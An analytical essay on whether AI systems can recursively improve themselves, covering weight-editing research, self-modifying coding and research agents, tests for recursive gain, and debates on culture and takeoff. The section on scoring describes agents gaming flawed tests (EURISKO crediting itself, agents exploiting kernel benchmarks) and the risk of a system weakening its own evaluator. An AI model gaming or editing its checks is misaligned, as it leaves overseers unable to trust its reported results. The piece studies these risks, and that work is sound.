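Gradient descent requires no understanding of the network. In a network with a trillion weights, testing the effect of each weight separately would take a trillion runs for a single example. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error and works back through the layers, finding all trillion slopes with about as much computation as three runs. But a slope gives only the effect of a tiny change to one weight, on the current examples, while all other weights stay the same, so researchers can't tell from it what the weight is for.

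Early accounts of self-improvement assumed an AI more like the chess program. In a 2008 example from Yudkowsky, an AI looks for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. It can then replace its own memory algorithm with the new one and immediately think better. A language model has no separate memory algorithm to replace, because factual recall, grammar and arithmetic share the same weights. Developers accepted this because learned systems work better. Programmers have never managed to write rules that recognise handwritten digits as well as a trained network does.

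### The argument from retraining

Sceptics conclude from these facts that no current AI could suddenly become much more capable by editing itself. A model that invents a better architecture must train a successor from random weights, which takes a lot of time, data and computing power and is hard to hide. In the fastest early scenarios, an AI went through many generations in a day. Ten generations a day would leave 2.4 hours for each, including training and testing.

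The argument needs four premises, and each could turn out to be false.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| A model can't usefully change its own weights without training | A model that can predict what a change to its weights will do |
| A better design needs a new network, trained from scratch | A way to transfer most of the old network's abilities to the new design |
| Training a strong network takes weeks or longer | Much more efficient training or much more computing power |
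| Changes outside the weights bring only small gains | A scaffold that makes the same weights far better at research |

The premise about training from scratch is only partly true today. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning improve an existing network and keep what it learned in pre-training. A new architecture usually must be trained from scratch, though the old model can supply some of its training data.

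Some sceptics add that rewriting would achieve little even if it were possible, because many problems take a minimum number of steps whatever the program. Sorting n items by comparing them, for instance, takes at least about n · log n steps in the worst case. If a problem takes n² steps, a hundred times as much computing power handles only ten times as many items. But these limits describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and they don't rule out a better program that does the same job with a thousandth of the computation. People learn from far less text than current models do, so large savings of this kind may well remain.

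### Editing single facts

The simplest direct edit changes one stored fact. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its input k, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. When the model reads a certain name, the output is Wk, which leads to the old answer. A different output, m, would lead to the new one. The smallest change to W that produces m is:

Δ = (m − Wk) · kᵀ / (k · k)

The edit also affects other inputs. For an input k′, the output shifts by (m − Wk) multiplied by (k · k′)/(k · k), which measures how far k′ overlaps with k. If the overlap is 10%, the output for k′ shifts by 10% of the full change. If 1,000 such edits each have a 10% effect on the same unrelated input, in random directions, together they shift its output by about three times as much as one full edit would (0.1 × √1,000). Practical methods include terms that protect other facts, but they don't remove the problem.

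In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made up to 20,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The model's scores on general language tests fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits with two common methods, and a more robust method failed after 8,000. Much of the model's ability depended on a few dominant patterns in each weight matrix, which repeated edits gradually distorted. When the researchers blocked the part of each edit that affected those patterns, the model kept about 86% of its general performance after 10,000 edits.

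Edits involving longer passages damage a model sooner. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two existing methods ruined a 7-billion-weight model within 100 such edits, while its own method preserved the model's general abilities through 500 edits.

Even a single edit often works less well than early tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that under more realistic testing, the success rate of ROME, a well-known method, drops from 96% to 74%, and the rate for another method, MEND, from 97% to 29%.

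*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic fault. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it gives the same answer after "is not". It does so even if the fact being inserted is that her language is not English. All nine methods tested failed on negated questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits create a shortcut from the name to the answer without changing the model's understanding. A research skill is far more complicated than a link between a name and a language, so these methods are a poor starting point for self-improvement.

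### Networks that generate weight updates

Researchers can also train a second network to produce the update. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built one that takes in a document and outputs a weight update meant to let a language model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The update took less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for gradient training on the same document. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its prompt.

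Such updates can be fast partly because they are small. In a later system, described in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a typical weight matrix has 2,560 × 9,728 entries, or about 25 million. The update is the product of two thin matrices that together contain only 16 × (2,560 + 9,728) numbers, or about 197,000.

Zhong and colleagues used a stricter version of the SQuAD test that asked for only the answer. The model scored 15.1 without the text or the update, 46.3 with the update and 71.1 with the text, so the update provided 56% of the benefit of reading. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, it provided only 18%. The shortfall was partly because the training questions had not asked for short answers.

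These systems are evidence against the claim that only gradient descent can find a useful weight change. A network can learn to predict in one step roughly the weight change that gradient descent would take many steps to reach. But the generator took 39,100 GPU-hours of gradient training, and it learned by imitating what the model could already do with the document in its context. A generator meant to improve reasoning would need examples of weight changes that do so, and somebody would first have to find those, probably by training.

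Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that storing an update for every document also becomes unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They found a better way to merge several updates into one of fixed size.

### Models that write their own training data

A model can also steer its own gradient training. In SEAL, the system described in Zweiger, Pari and colleagues' *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A program trains the model on the notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning favours the notes that led to the best scores, so the model learns to write notes it learns more from.

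| What the model trained on | Questions it answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, a small model chose its own training settings and how to vary the examples for visual puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised the share of successful attempts from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model solved all eight when people chose the settings.

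SEAL is recursive in the strict sense, since the model gets better at producing its own improvements, but so far the recursion is weak. Most of the gain on the reading test came in the first two rounds, perhaps because the notes had already become simple statements that were easy to learn. Trying each set of notes also requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five sets each would take two to three hours if the trials ran one after another. As the model learned new passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones.

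### Learning during use

Forgetting is the main obstacle to continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works. If continual learning worked well, an AI system doing research could learn from each experiment without waiting for the next model release, which would shorten each round of self-improvement.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this by teaching models just twenty facts, one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it, and later facts interfered with earlier ones. Varied examples helped more than repetition. Some forgotten facts still affected the probabilities the models assigned.

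Many improvements don't require new weights, because a scaffold can store notes and retrieve them later. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several approaches and finds that compressing a model's working notes made the model more efficient but barely helped it learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was best at keeping up with changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the scoring.

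*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model already in use is losing its certification, rather than the computing time. Safety reviews and other tests apply to one particular set of weights, so any change puts their results in doubt. A company might repeat fewer of these tests for a model it uses only in its own research, but it would still need to know whether each update had damaged the model.

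### From repairing a network to designing one

In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan reported that a language model had improved itself without gradient training. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model had access to all 27 billion of its weights and to its graded answers to mathematics problems. It looked for a pattern of internal activity that separated finished answers from those that had run out of tokens, then changed its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and a second, independent editing session also produced a significant gain.

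The team also gave models damaged copies of themselves to repair. Larger models did better, as Downes (2026) notes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary named after the team's paper.

This result refutes the claim that a model can improve only through gradient training. But the main edit corrected a flaw in the model's behavior, which helped it finish its answers. The model probably already had most of the mathematical ability behind them. This is a much smaller change than the redesigned thinking Yudkowsky had in mind.

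An AI designing a new circuit (a group of weights that performs a chosen computation) would need to know how the network represents the problem and which computation would work better. It would then have to write that computation into the weights without disturbing the network's other computations. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, so far helps mostly with diagnosis. Researchers can often find a pattern linked to some behaviour and strengthen or weaken that pattern. The failed fact edits show that a change can produce the right output for the wrong reason. None of the experiments described here installed a new method of reasoning that someone had designed.

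Some people expect AI systems to become good at predicting the effects of weight changes, much as they learned to predict how proteins fold. That is possible, and the repair results are an early sign of it. The system would still have to run many experiments to learn which changes help, and ordinary training might reach the same result with less computation.

### How much of the objection survives

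The most common reply is that an AI should edit the program that trains the network rather than the weights. The weights resemble compiled code, the machine instructions that a computer generates from a program and that people rarely read. The training program, which defines the network, prepares the data and runs the training, resembles source code. For a small language model, it can be as short as a few hundred lines. An AI can read and improve it like any other program, and agents already do. But training a large model takes far longer than compiling a program, which usually takes seconds or minutes.

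Gradient training can also be a form of self-modification. A model that writes training examples, grades answers and chooses the next set of problems strongly influences its successor, even though gradient descent changes the weights. This self-improvement loop doesn't require the model to understand its own weights.

Another reply is that the difficulty has to be overcome only once. An AI that is better than people at designing AI would have good reason to design successors that are easier to improve. Once it did, the rounds of improvement could become much shorter.

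Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason to think a new kind of AI could arrive soon. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Companies could scale up the new kind of AI quickly because they already have the chips.

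The rule is crude, and a new paradigm may not be easier to edit. Astral Codex Ten expects the next paradigm to use neural networks too, probably with deep learning, so its weights could be just as hard to read. Nobody has shown that a system can be both as capable as today's models and as easy to modify as ordinary software. If such a design exists, switching to it would delay the self-improvement loop once but wouldn't slow every later round.

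The objection is still right about speed. As long as large improvements need a new training run, each generation takes at least as long as that run. This minimum doesn't change the returns parameter r in the growth equation, because r depends on how much research each improvement takes, not on whether anyone can read the resulting network. The minimum rules out singular growth but not fast exponential growth. If each round took three months and doubled the software's efficiency, the software would become 16 times as efficient every year, even if no model edited its own weights.

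## AI systems that rewrite code, agents and training methods

An AI agent can edit the ordinary software around a model without understanding the model's weights. Systems that do this repeat a cycle in which a language model proposes a change, a computer runs the changed program, and an automatic test scores the result. The system keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise discards it. This can work even if most proposals are useless, as long as the test identifies the few that help.

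What such a system may change determines how soon it benefits from its own work.

| What the system may change | Example | When the change helps the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code that runs on the chips | AlphaEvolve | When its own model runs on the faster code, or after a successor trains with it |
| Training recipe | Autoresearch | After a successor trains with it |
| Learning rule | Learned optimisers | After a successor trains with it |
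| Its own scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² | In the next round |

### Low-level code

Google DeepMind (2025) built AlphaEvolve to improve programs whose quality a computer can measure. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs that all attempt the same task. In each round, a language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the new versions. The best become starting points for the next round.

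AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply the large matrices in Google's Gemini models by improving the kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. The new kernel was 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the old kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast one would have cut the total by no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a feedback loop, but the gain from a single pass is very small.

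AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a common kernel in transformer models, up to 32.5% faster. Its improvements to data-centre scheduling recover 0.7% of Google's computing resources, according to Google Cloud. The labour saved may matter more, since optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. By 2026, AlphaEvolve was also working on circuit designs for Google's next AI chips, according to daily.dev, which extends the self-improvement loop to hardware.

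### Training recipes

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let a coding agent work for two days on the program that trains a small language model (Fortune, March 2026). His system, autoresearch, changes the program, trains the model for a few minutes and checks one number, the model's error on text kept out of training. It can do about 12 runs an hour on one chip.

About 20 of the roughly 700 experiments, or one in 35, produced a lasting improvement. Karpathy then applied these changes together to a somewhat larger model. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

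The program had already been improved before then, and nanochat, the project it belongs to, tracks the improvements on a leaderboard. Two changes in early February cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76. The next entry, a switch to a different training dataset, appears to have cut it to 2.02. After a second round of autoresearch, the record was 1.65 hours on 14 March, according to RepoPilot. The change of dataset therefore seems to have saved twice as much time as the two rounds of autoresearch combined.

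The second round saved 8%, a little less than the first, but two rounds are too few to show that the gains were levelling off. Prime Intellect's agents gained only 2% on a similar benchmark where people had already searched hard for improvements, so the size of the gains may depend mainly on how many easy improvements people have missed.

Autoresearch did not make the agent better, because the model the agent was training was only about as good as GPT-2. For the improvement to be recursive, the same kind of change would have to work when training the agent's successor, where each test takes far more compute.

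### Learning rules and earlier attempts

A more ambitious approach is to change how networks learn. In ordinary gradient descent, a fixed formula turns the slope of the error into a change in each weight. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network that receives the slopes and outputs the changes. Researchers train this network by using it to train other networks and adjusting it so that those networks learn faster. Each trial requires a training run, so the search takes a lot of compute.

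Other researchers search through short programs instead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples: AutoML-Zero, which searches for whole learning algorithms, and a search for update rules that produced Lion, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount and uses recent gradients only to choose the direction. In reinforcement learning, machine-discovered rules have also worked in environments that were not used to discover them.

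In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, published in early 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope listed eleven alternatives to the standard methods. They included learned optimisers that optimise themselves, networks that edit their own weights, simulated evolution of network designs and language models that rewrite their own training data. Pope wrote that "mostly, these don't work very well", and that the standard methods lead because they beat all these alternatives. One exception combines reinforcement learning with AI-rewritten training data. Anthropic used it to train its models to follow a set of written principles, and it fitted easily into existing methods.

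Nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's 2013 report, Beren reached a similar conclusion in the LessWrong post *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*. Beren knew of no automatically designed learning method in widespread use, and considered designing such methods automatically the least successful form of self-improvement so far. Beren also guessed, with 65% confidence, that repeatedly training a model on its own output brings diminishing returns.

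Beren inferred from the scaling laws that enlarging existing models would not by itself cause a rapid takeoff, because each gain takes more data and computation than the last. The inference depends on how much a lower prediction error helps a system obtain more computing power, which Beren named as the main uncertainty.

Both judgements predate capable coding agents, and Beren expected that better coding tools might change the situation. The earlier searches mostly tried variations without any knowledge of the field, while a language model can use published research to propose changes. Even so, most agents tested on AI4AI-Bench, which measures how well AI systems improve AI, did not modify the core learning algorithm, according to a Chinese overview, Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026).

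### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Scaffolds are the easiest part to improve because no model has to be retrained. In an early experiment called STOP, researchers had a program that improves other programs work on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The loop apparently works only if the model is good enough that its changes help more than they hurt.

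In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a deliberately simple coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version could still edit software, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring versions turned out to be useful, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents.

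The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The successful changes were fairly ordinary, such as a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts and selects the best. The final agents performed about as well as good open-source agents designed by people, but not as well as the best commercial ones. Much of the gain therefore came from catching up with what engineers already knew.

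Scaffold improvements can carry over to the next model. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout the SWE-bench run. When they switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. In its inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code and a fixed amount of money, and tries to improve the code as much as possible. In its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's program. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets better results on data that it had no access to while it worked.

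Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, the last of which was number 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 of Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

One change made the agent divide its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, instead of always building on its best solution so far. The agent favours the strategies that have been working. Another change had it summarise earlier attempts in its prompts instead of repeating them all, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

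Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a field that the loop's own tasks did not cover. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. But the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

### Testing for recursive gain

All these systems improve something, but an intelligence explosion requires recursive gain, in which the improved system is better at making the next improvement. By the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a system must help build its successor, and the successor must either need less work than its predecessor to make an improvement of similar size or make a larger improvement on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole chain of systems.

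The test measures each improvement from the score of the system that makes it. Suppose an agent with a score of 40 needs 100 hours of computation to produce a successor with a score of 50. To pass, that successor has to gain another ten points in less than 100 hours. If it needs 150, it fails, even if the old agent would have needed 200 hours to get from 50 to 60.

Sunehag's criterion corresponds to the returns parameter r. With λ = 1 and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency takes less computation than the one before if and only if r is above 1, so for doublings of efficiency, the criterion is the condition for acceleration. A weaker test gives the old and new systems the same starting point and the same budget. In the example, the successor passes the weaker test because it needs 150 hours instead of 200. Passing shows that the feedback exists but not that it is strong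 enough to overcome rising difficulty.

Shorter times between improvements don't show recursive gain either. Suppose one improvement takes ten weeks of researchers' work and two weeks of computation. Agents then take over most of the researchers' work, so the next improvement takes three weeks of human work and six weeks of computation on the same chips. If people and chips work in parallel, the time per improvement falls from ten weeks to six, even though computation has tripled.

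The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment included a version of the weaker test. In a second run, the original agent made all the modifications, even as later agents improved. Its gains soon tapered off, while those of the self-improving run continued. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends this kind of control because it shows whether changing the improver contributes to later gains. But Zhang and colleagues gave both runs the same number of rounds, and some of the evolved agents attempt a task several times, so part of the evolved agents' advantage may come from extra computation.

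Zhang and colleagues also assume that a better coding agent is better at modifying itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, instead judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. By that measure, an agent whose own score is average can be the best one to build on.

Srikanth and colleagues tested recursive gain more directly. They let the agent from step 47 rewrite its own code, and compared it with the human-built agent rewriting the same code. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps. The self-improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but their average final grades were nearly the same, at 0.780 and 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the runs differed so much. The original run had also ended at 0.778, so it and both agents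 in this test may have come close to the highest grade this model could reach on these tasks with this budget.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system improves a model with 35 billion parameters by changing the model's training data, scaffold and weights in rounds of equal budget. After each round, another part of the system revises the rules for deciding what to change next. The first round raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Starting from the resulting system each time, Tan and colleagues then compared the two sets of rules, and the original rules added 4.9 points while the revised ones added 7.2.

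The revised improver was therefore about 50% more productive on the same task, which passes the weaker test. It failed Sunehag's test because the gain from the same budget fell from 10.9 points in the first round to 7.2 in the second and 1.4 in the fifth. Without the revisions, the fifth-round gain was 0.7 points. When six leading models improved only their data and scaffolds, their average gain fell from 7.3 points in the first round to 2.8 and then 1.2.

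Part of this decline comes from the benchmarks. The six leading models had reached an average of 91% by the third round, which left little room for improvement. Tan and colleagues also give a more general reason, which is that a closed loop can make better use of what a model already knows, but new knowledge has to come from outside, for example from a test result, a document or an experiment.

None of these experiments shows recursive gain by Sunehag's criterion, and the strongest of them suggests that the gains fade. But they are weak evidence about the whole loop at an AI company, where people and agents also build new models from scratch. The gains that have levelled off so far come mainly from improvements around one existing model. The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that a better model can renew the gains from scaffolding.

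### How scoring limits the loop

A self-improvement loop keeps changes that raise its test score, including those that exploit flaws in the test. Douglas Lenat encountered this in 1981 with EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own problem-solving rules. According to Huxiu, one rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. Its usefulness score rose almost to the maximum, though it had discovered nothing itself.

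Random error causes a similar problem without any trick. Suppose an agent tries 99 changes that make no real difference, and the test has a typical random error of one point. The luckiest change will look about 2.5 points better than the original. If the agent accepts it, every later change has to beat an inflated score and builds on one that did nothing. Trying more changes makes the problem worse unless the test also becomes more precise.

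Hidden tests reduce both problems. The agent works with one set of results, and a separate program scores it on data the agent cannot see, so a trick that works only on the visible test brings no lasting advantage. But a hidden test becomes less reliable as the system uses it to choose among many candidates, since some will score well on that particular data by luck. The four outside benchmarks in the AIDE² study are better evidence than the rising grade because they never influenced which rewrites the system kept.

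Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often their agents exploited a flawed score. They asked the agents to speed up kernels on an isolated test, then checked how much of the gain carried over to real training programs. The original agent exploited the test in 55% of 38 cases, the final one in 32% and the human-built one in 39%. The decline from the original agent to the final one is encouraging, but the final agent exploited the test in only three fewer cases than the human-built one.

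The agent and the test weren't fully separate in that study either. One scoring program crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. Still, some of the rise in its grade may have come from more lenient scoring, and a system that can repair its own test may also be able to weaken it. Tan and colleagues avoid this by preventing every part of their system from editing the final test.

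Even with a perfectly protected test, the loop can improve only what the test can score. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% measure progress by something a computer can check, such as software tests or known answers. Self-improvement loops are rare where experts have to judge the result, as they do when the task is to choose a good research question.

The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore counts a loop as recursive only if the system also makes its tests harder without becoming able to cheat on them. It reports no known public system that does so. Sunehag, by contrast, holds the evaluator fixed, which is better for measuring whether improvements are taking fewer resources. But once most candidates pass a fixed test, the test no longer distinguishes them, and for now people write the harder replacement. If each new test takes more work to write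 and check than the last, β in the growth equation rises and r falls.

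## Accumulated culture as a source of intelligence

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² keep useful changes, so later agents can build on earlier ones. People do the same through culture, by teaching, imitating and writing things down. Many sceptics think humans became powerful through this accumulation rather than through any improvement in individual intelligence, and conclude that a cleverer AI would achieve less than its designers expect.

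Human brains have been about the same size for at least 100,000 years, while people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including by using technology. Techne has grown enormously, but individual intelligence has changed little.

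### Evidence that groups store skills

Anthropologists call knowledge that builds up over generations cumulative culture. A community can lose it without becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many older members of an Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors didn't know how to make kayaks or bows, and the group went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught the group how to make them.

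The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that small populations lose skills even without a disaster. In his model, all learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than the original, but a few do better through luck or a good idea, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. With N learners, average skill changes each generation by:

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

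Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary (this β is unrelated to the one in the growth equation). A skill survives only if N is large enough to make the total positive. That takes about 620 people if α is seven times β. Harder skills take more people, about 1,700 if α is eight times β and about 4,600 if it is nine times β. Progress therefore rises only with the logarithm of the number of people.

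Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants, who neither made bone tools nor caught fish, though their ancestors had done both. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 comparison of ten Pacific island societies also fits the model. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea with a computer game in which groups of 2 to 16 players learned to make a fishing net. The larger groups were more likely to keep the design and improve it.

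Critics dispute how much of this is due to population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that people often don't copy the most skilled person, and that among hunter-gatherers the number of tools depends more on environmental risks than on population. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because hunting seals was more productive. The Inuit case is harder to explain this way, because the group wanted kayaks and took them up again as soon as someone could teach them.

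Culture also needs brains that can learn it. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the three million years before culture began to grow rapidly. The evidence therefore shows that culture was necessary for modern human abilities, but better brains may also have been important.

### Pope's argument that the human jump happened once

People who expect a sudden jump in AI often point to human history. Evolution took millions of years to produce small improvements, and then humans transformed the planet in a few thousand. The researcher Nate Soares predicted a similar "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that keep it in line with human goals stop working.

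Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI lacks. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die because evolution passes on only genes. Once humans could pass on much of what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution.

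Pope estimates the size of this change by comparing how often brains and evolution update. A brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The estimate is crude because it treats one update in one brain as equal to a generation of natural selection, but even if it is a thousand times too high, culture still advances about 100 times as fast.

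AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They would if they trained a vast number of networks, deleted each one and kept only a slight change to the design. Instead, they spend most of their computation on one large run and use small runs to plan it. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

A new model learns from text that people and earlier models have written, so it already has a form of culture. It often starts from random weights, which discards the computation used to train earlier models. But each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + ...), so reusing that work would gain little.

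Pope allows that AI progress could be fast and names two feedback loops that could cause this: AI systems doing AI research, and AI systems collecting new training data for themselves. Pope expects neither to produce as large a relative jump as culture did. The argument therefore removes one reason to expect an explosion but does not change the growth equation.

### Objections to Pope

The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that animals have many ways to pass on information without genes, such as young animals imitating their parents and beavers inheriting dams. He argues that if evolution found such channels so often, the lack of one can't explain why only humans made such rapid progress. Pope replies that these other channels already carry as much as they can. A dam gives each generation of beavers the same head start, while human culture gives each generation a bigger one than the last. Pope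 accepts that other conditions were necessary too, and does not try to explain why humans in particular met them.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argues that explaining one event in human history doesn't justify dropping evolution as evidence altogether. He also thinks culture closely resembles Pope's two feedback loops, AI research and data collection, because people work out how to teach other people and create material to teach them with. Pope considers the resemblance weak for AI research and moderate for data collection. He recommends modelling the causes of each process separately, and says the lessons that carry over from evolution are obvious, such as that more optimisation brings faster progress.

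A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggested there might be a "culture overhang". Above some level of understanding, an AI might suddenly learn much more from the text it has already read, as a good student learns more from a library than a weak one. The commenter offered this as an intuition, and nobody in the discussion measured where such a threshold might be.

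The most substantial objection comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) divides cultural progress into three parts: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Byrnes thinks Pope explains only the first. Language models pass on ideas very well, but if they can't distinguish sound ideas from unsound ones, they will pass on a great deal of nonsense.

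Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though they received no new data. Mathematicians made progress this way for centuries without programs to check their proofs, because they could judge whether an idea made sense. A system that had this ability in every field could advance far beyond existing human knowledge, and Byrnes expects a sharp change when AI acquires this ability.

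Pope replies on LessWrong that learning of this kind requires a system to be better at recognising good work than at producing it. Where language models have that advantage, they can already train on their own best outputs. The model has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, as with any training on checked answers. Byrnes responds that people's judgement improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. Pope acknowledges that a model's judgement might also improve as its work does.

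In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no public model combined all three parts to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. These proofs are weaker evidence about fields such as economics or military strategy, because a computer can check a proof. But finding a long proof also takes judgement about which ideas to pursue.

Byrnes identifies something that Pope's account leaves out, but a missing ability could develop gradually. Another participant in the discussion argued that a jump would require a large and sudden improvement in algorithms, and that self-directed learning is no more likely to produce one than any other line of research.

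### Chollet's claim that civilisation is the intelligent system

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible, partly because a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes language, tools, books and other people. He noted that a gifted person 10,000 years ago grew up with a language of fewer than 5,000 words and no writing, and could achieve little by modern standards. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world today either. Since no individual could build a human-level AI alone, Chollet concluded that no single AI will build a better one alone. He also wrote that civilisation has long been improving itself, and that its progress has been roughly linear.

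Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that civilisation also built up human Go knowledge over centuries, in games and books, and that AlphaGo Zero overtook it in three days without using any of it. He argued that the narrow range of human ability does not show what a different kind of mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee does not show the limits of primates. He also asked how humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees if intelligence counts for so little outside its culture.

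He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who chose their moves together online. The game is good evidence that many minds combine inefficiently. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents, so the game isn't evidence that a mind can do without accumulated culture. Unlike knowledge of Go, scientific culture also includes the results of experiments, which a system can't reproduce by thinking.

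Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster but can't run physical experiments any faster. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, but even that would mean brains had been a bottleneck. In the growth equation, a 50-fold speedup corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is roughly 50.

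Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about the historical record. Chollet points out that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science and blames bureaucracy for the lack of acceleration. But he rejects the general claim that self-improving systems grow linearly, because the world economy has grown exponentially.

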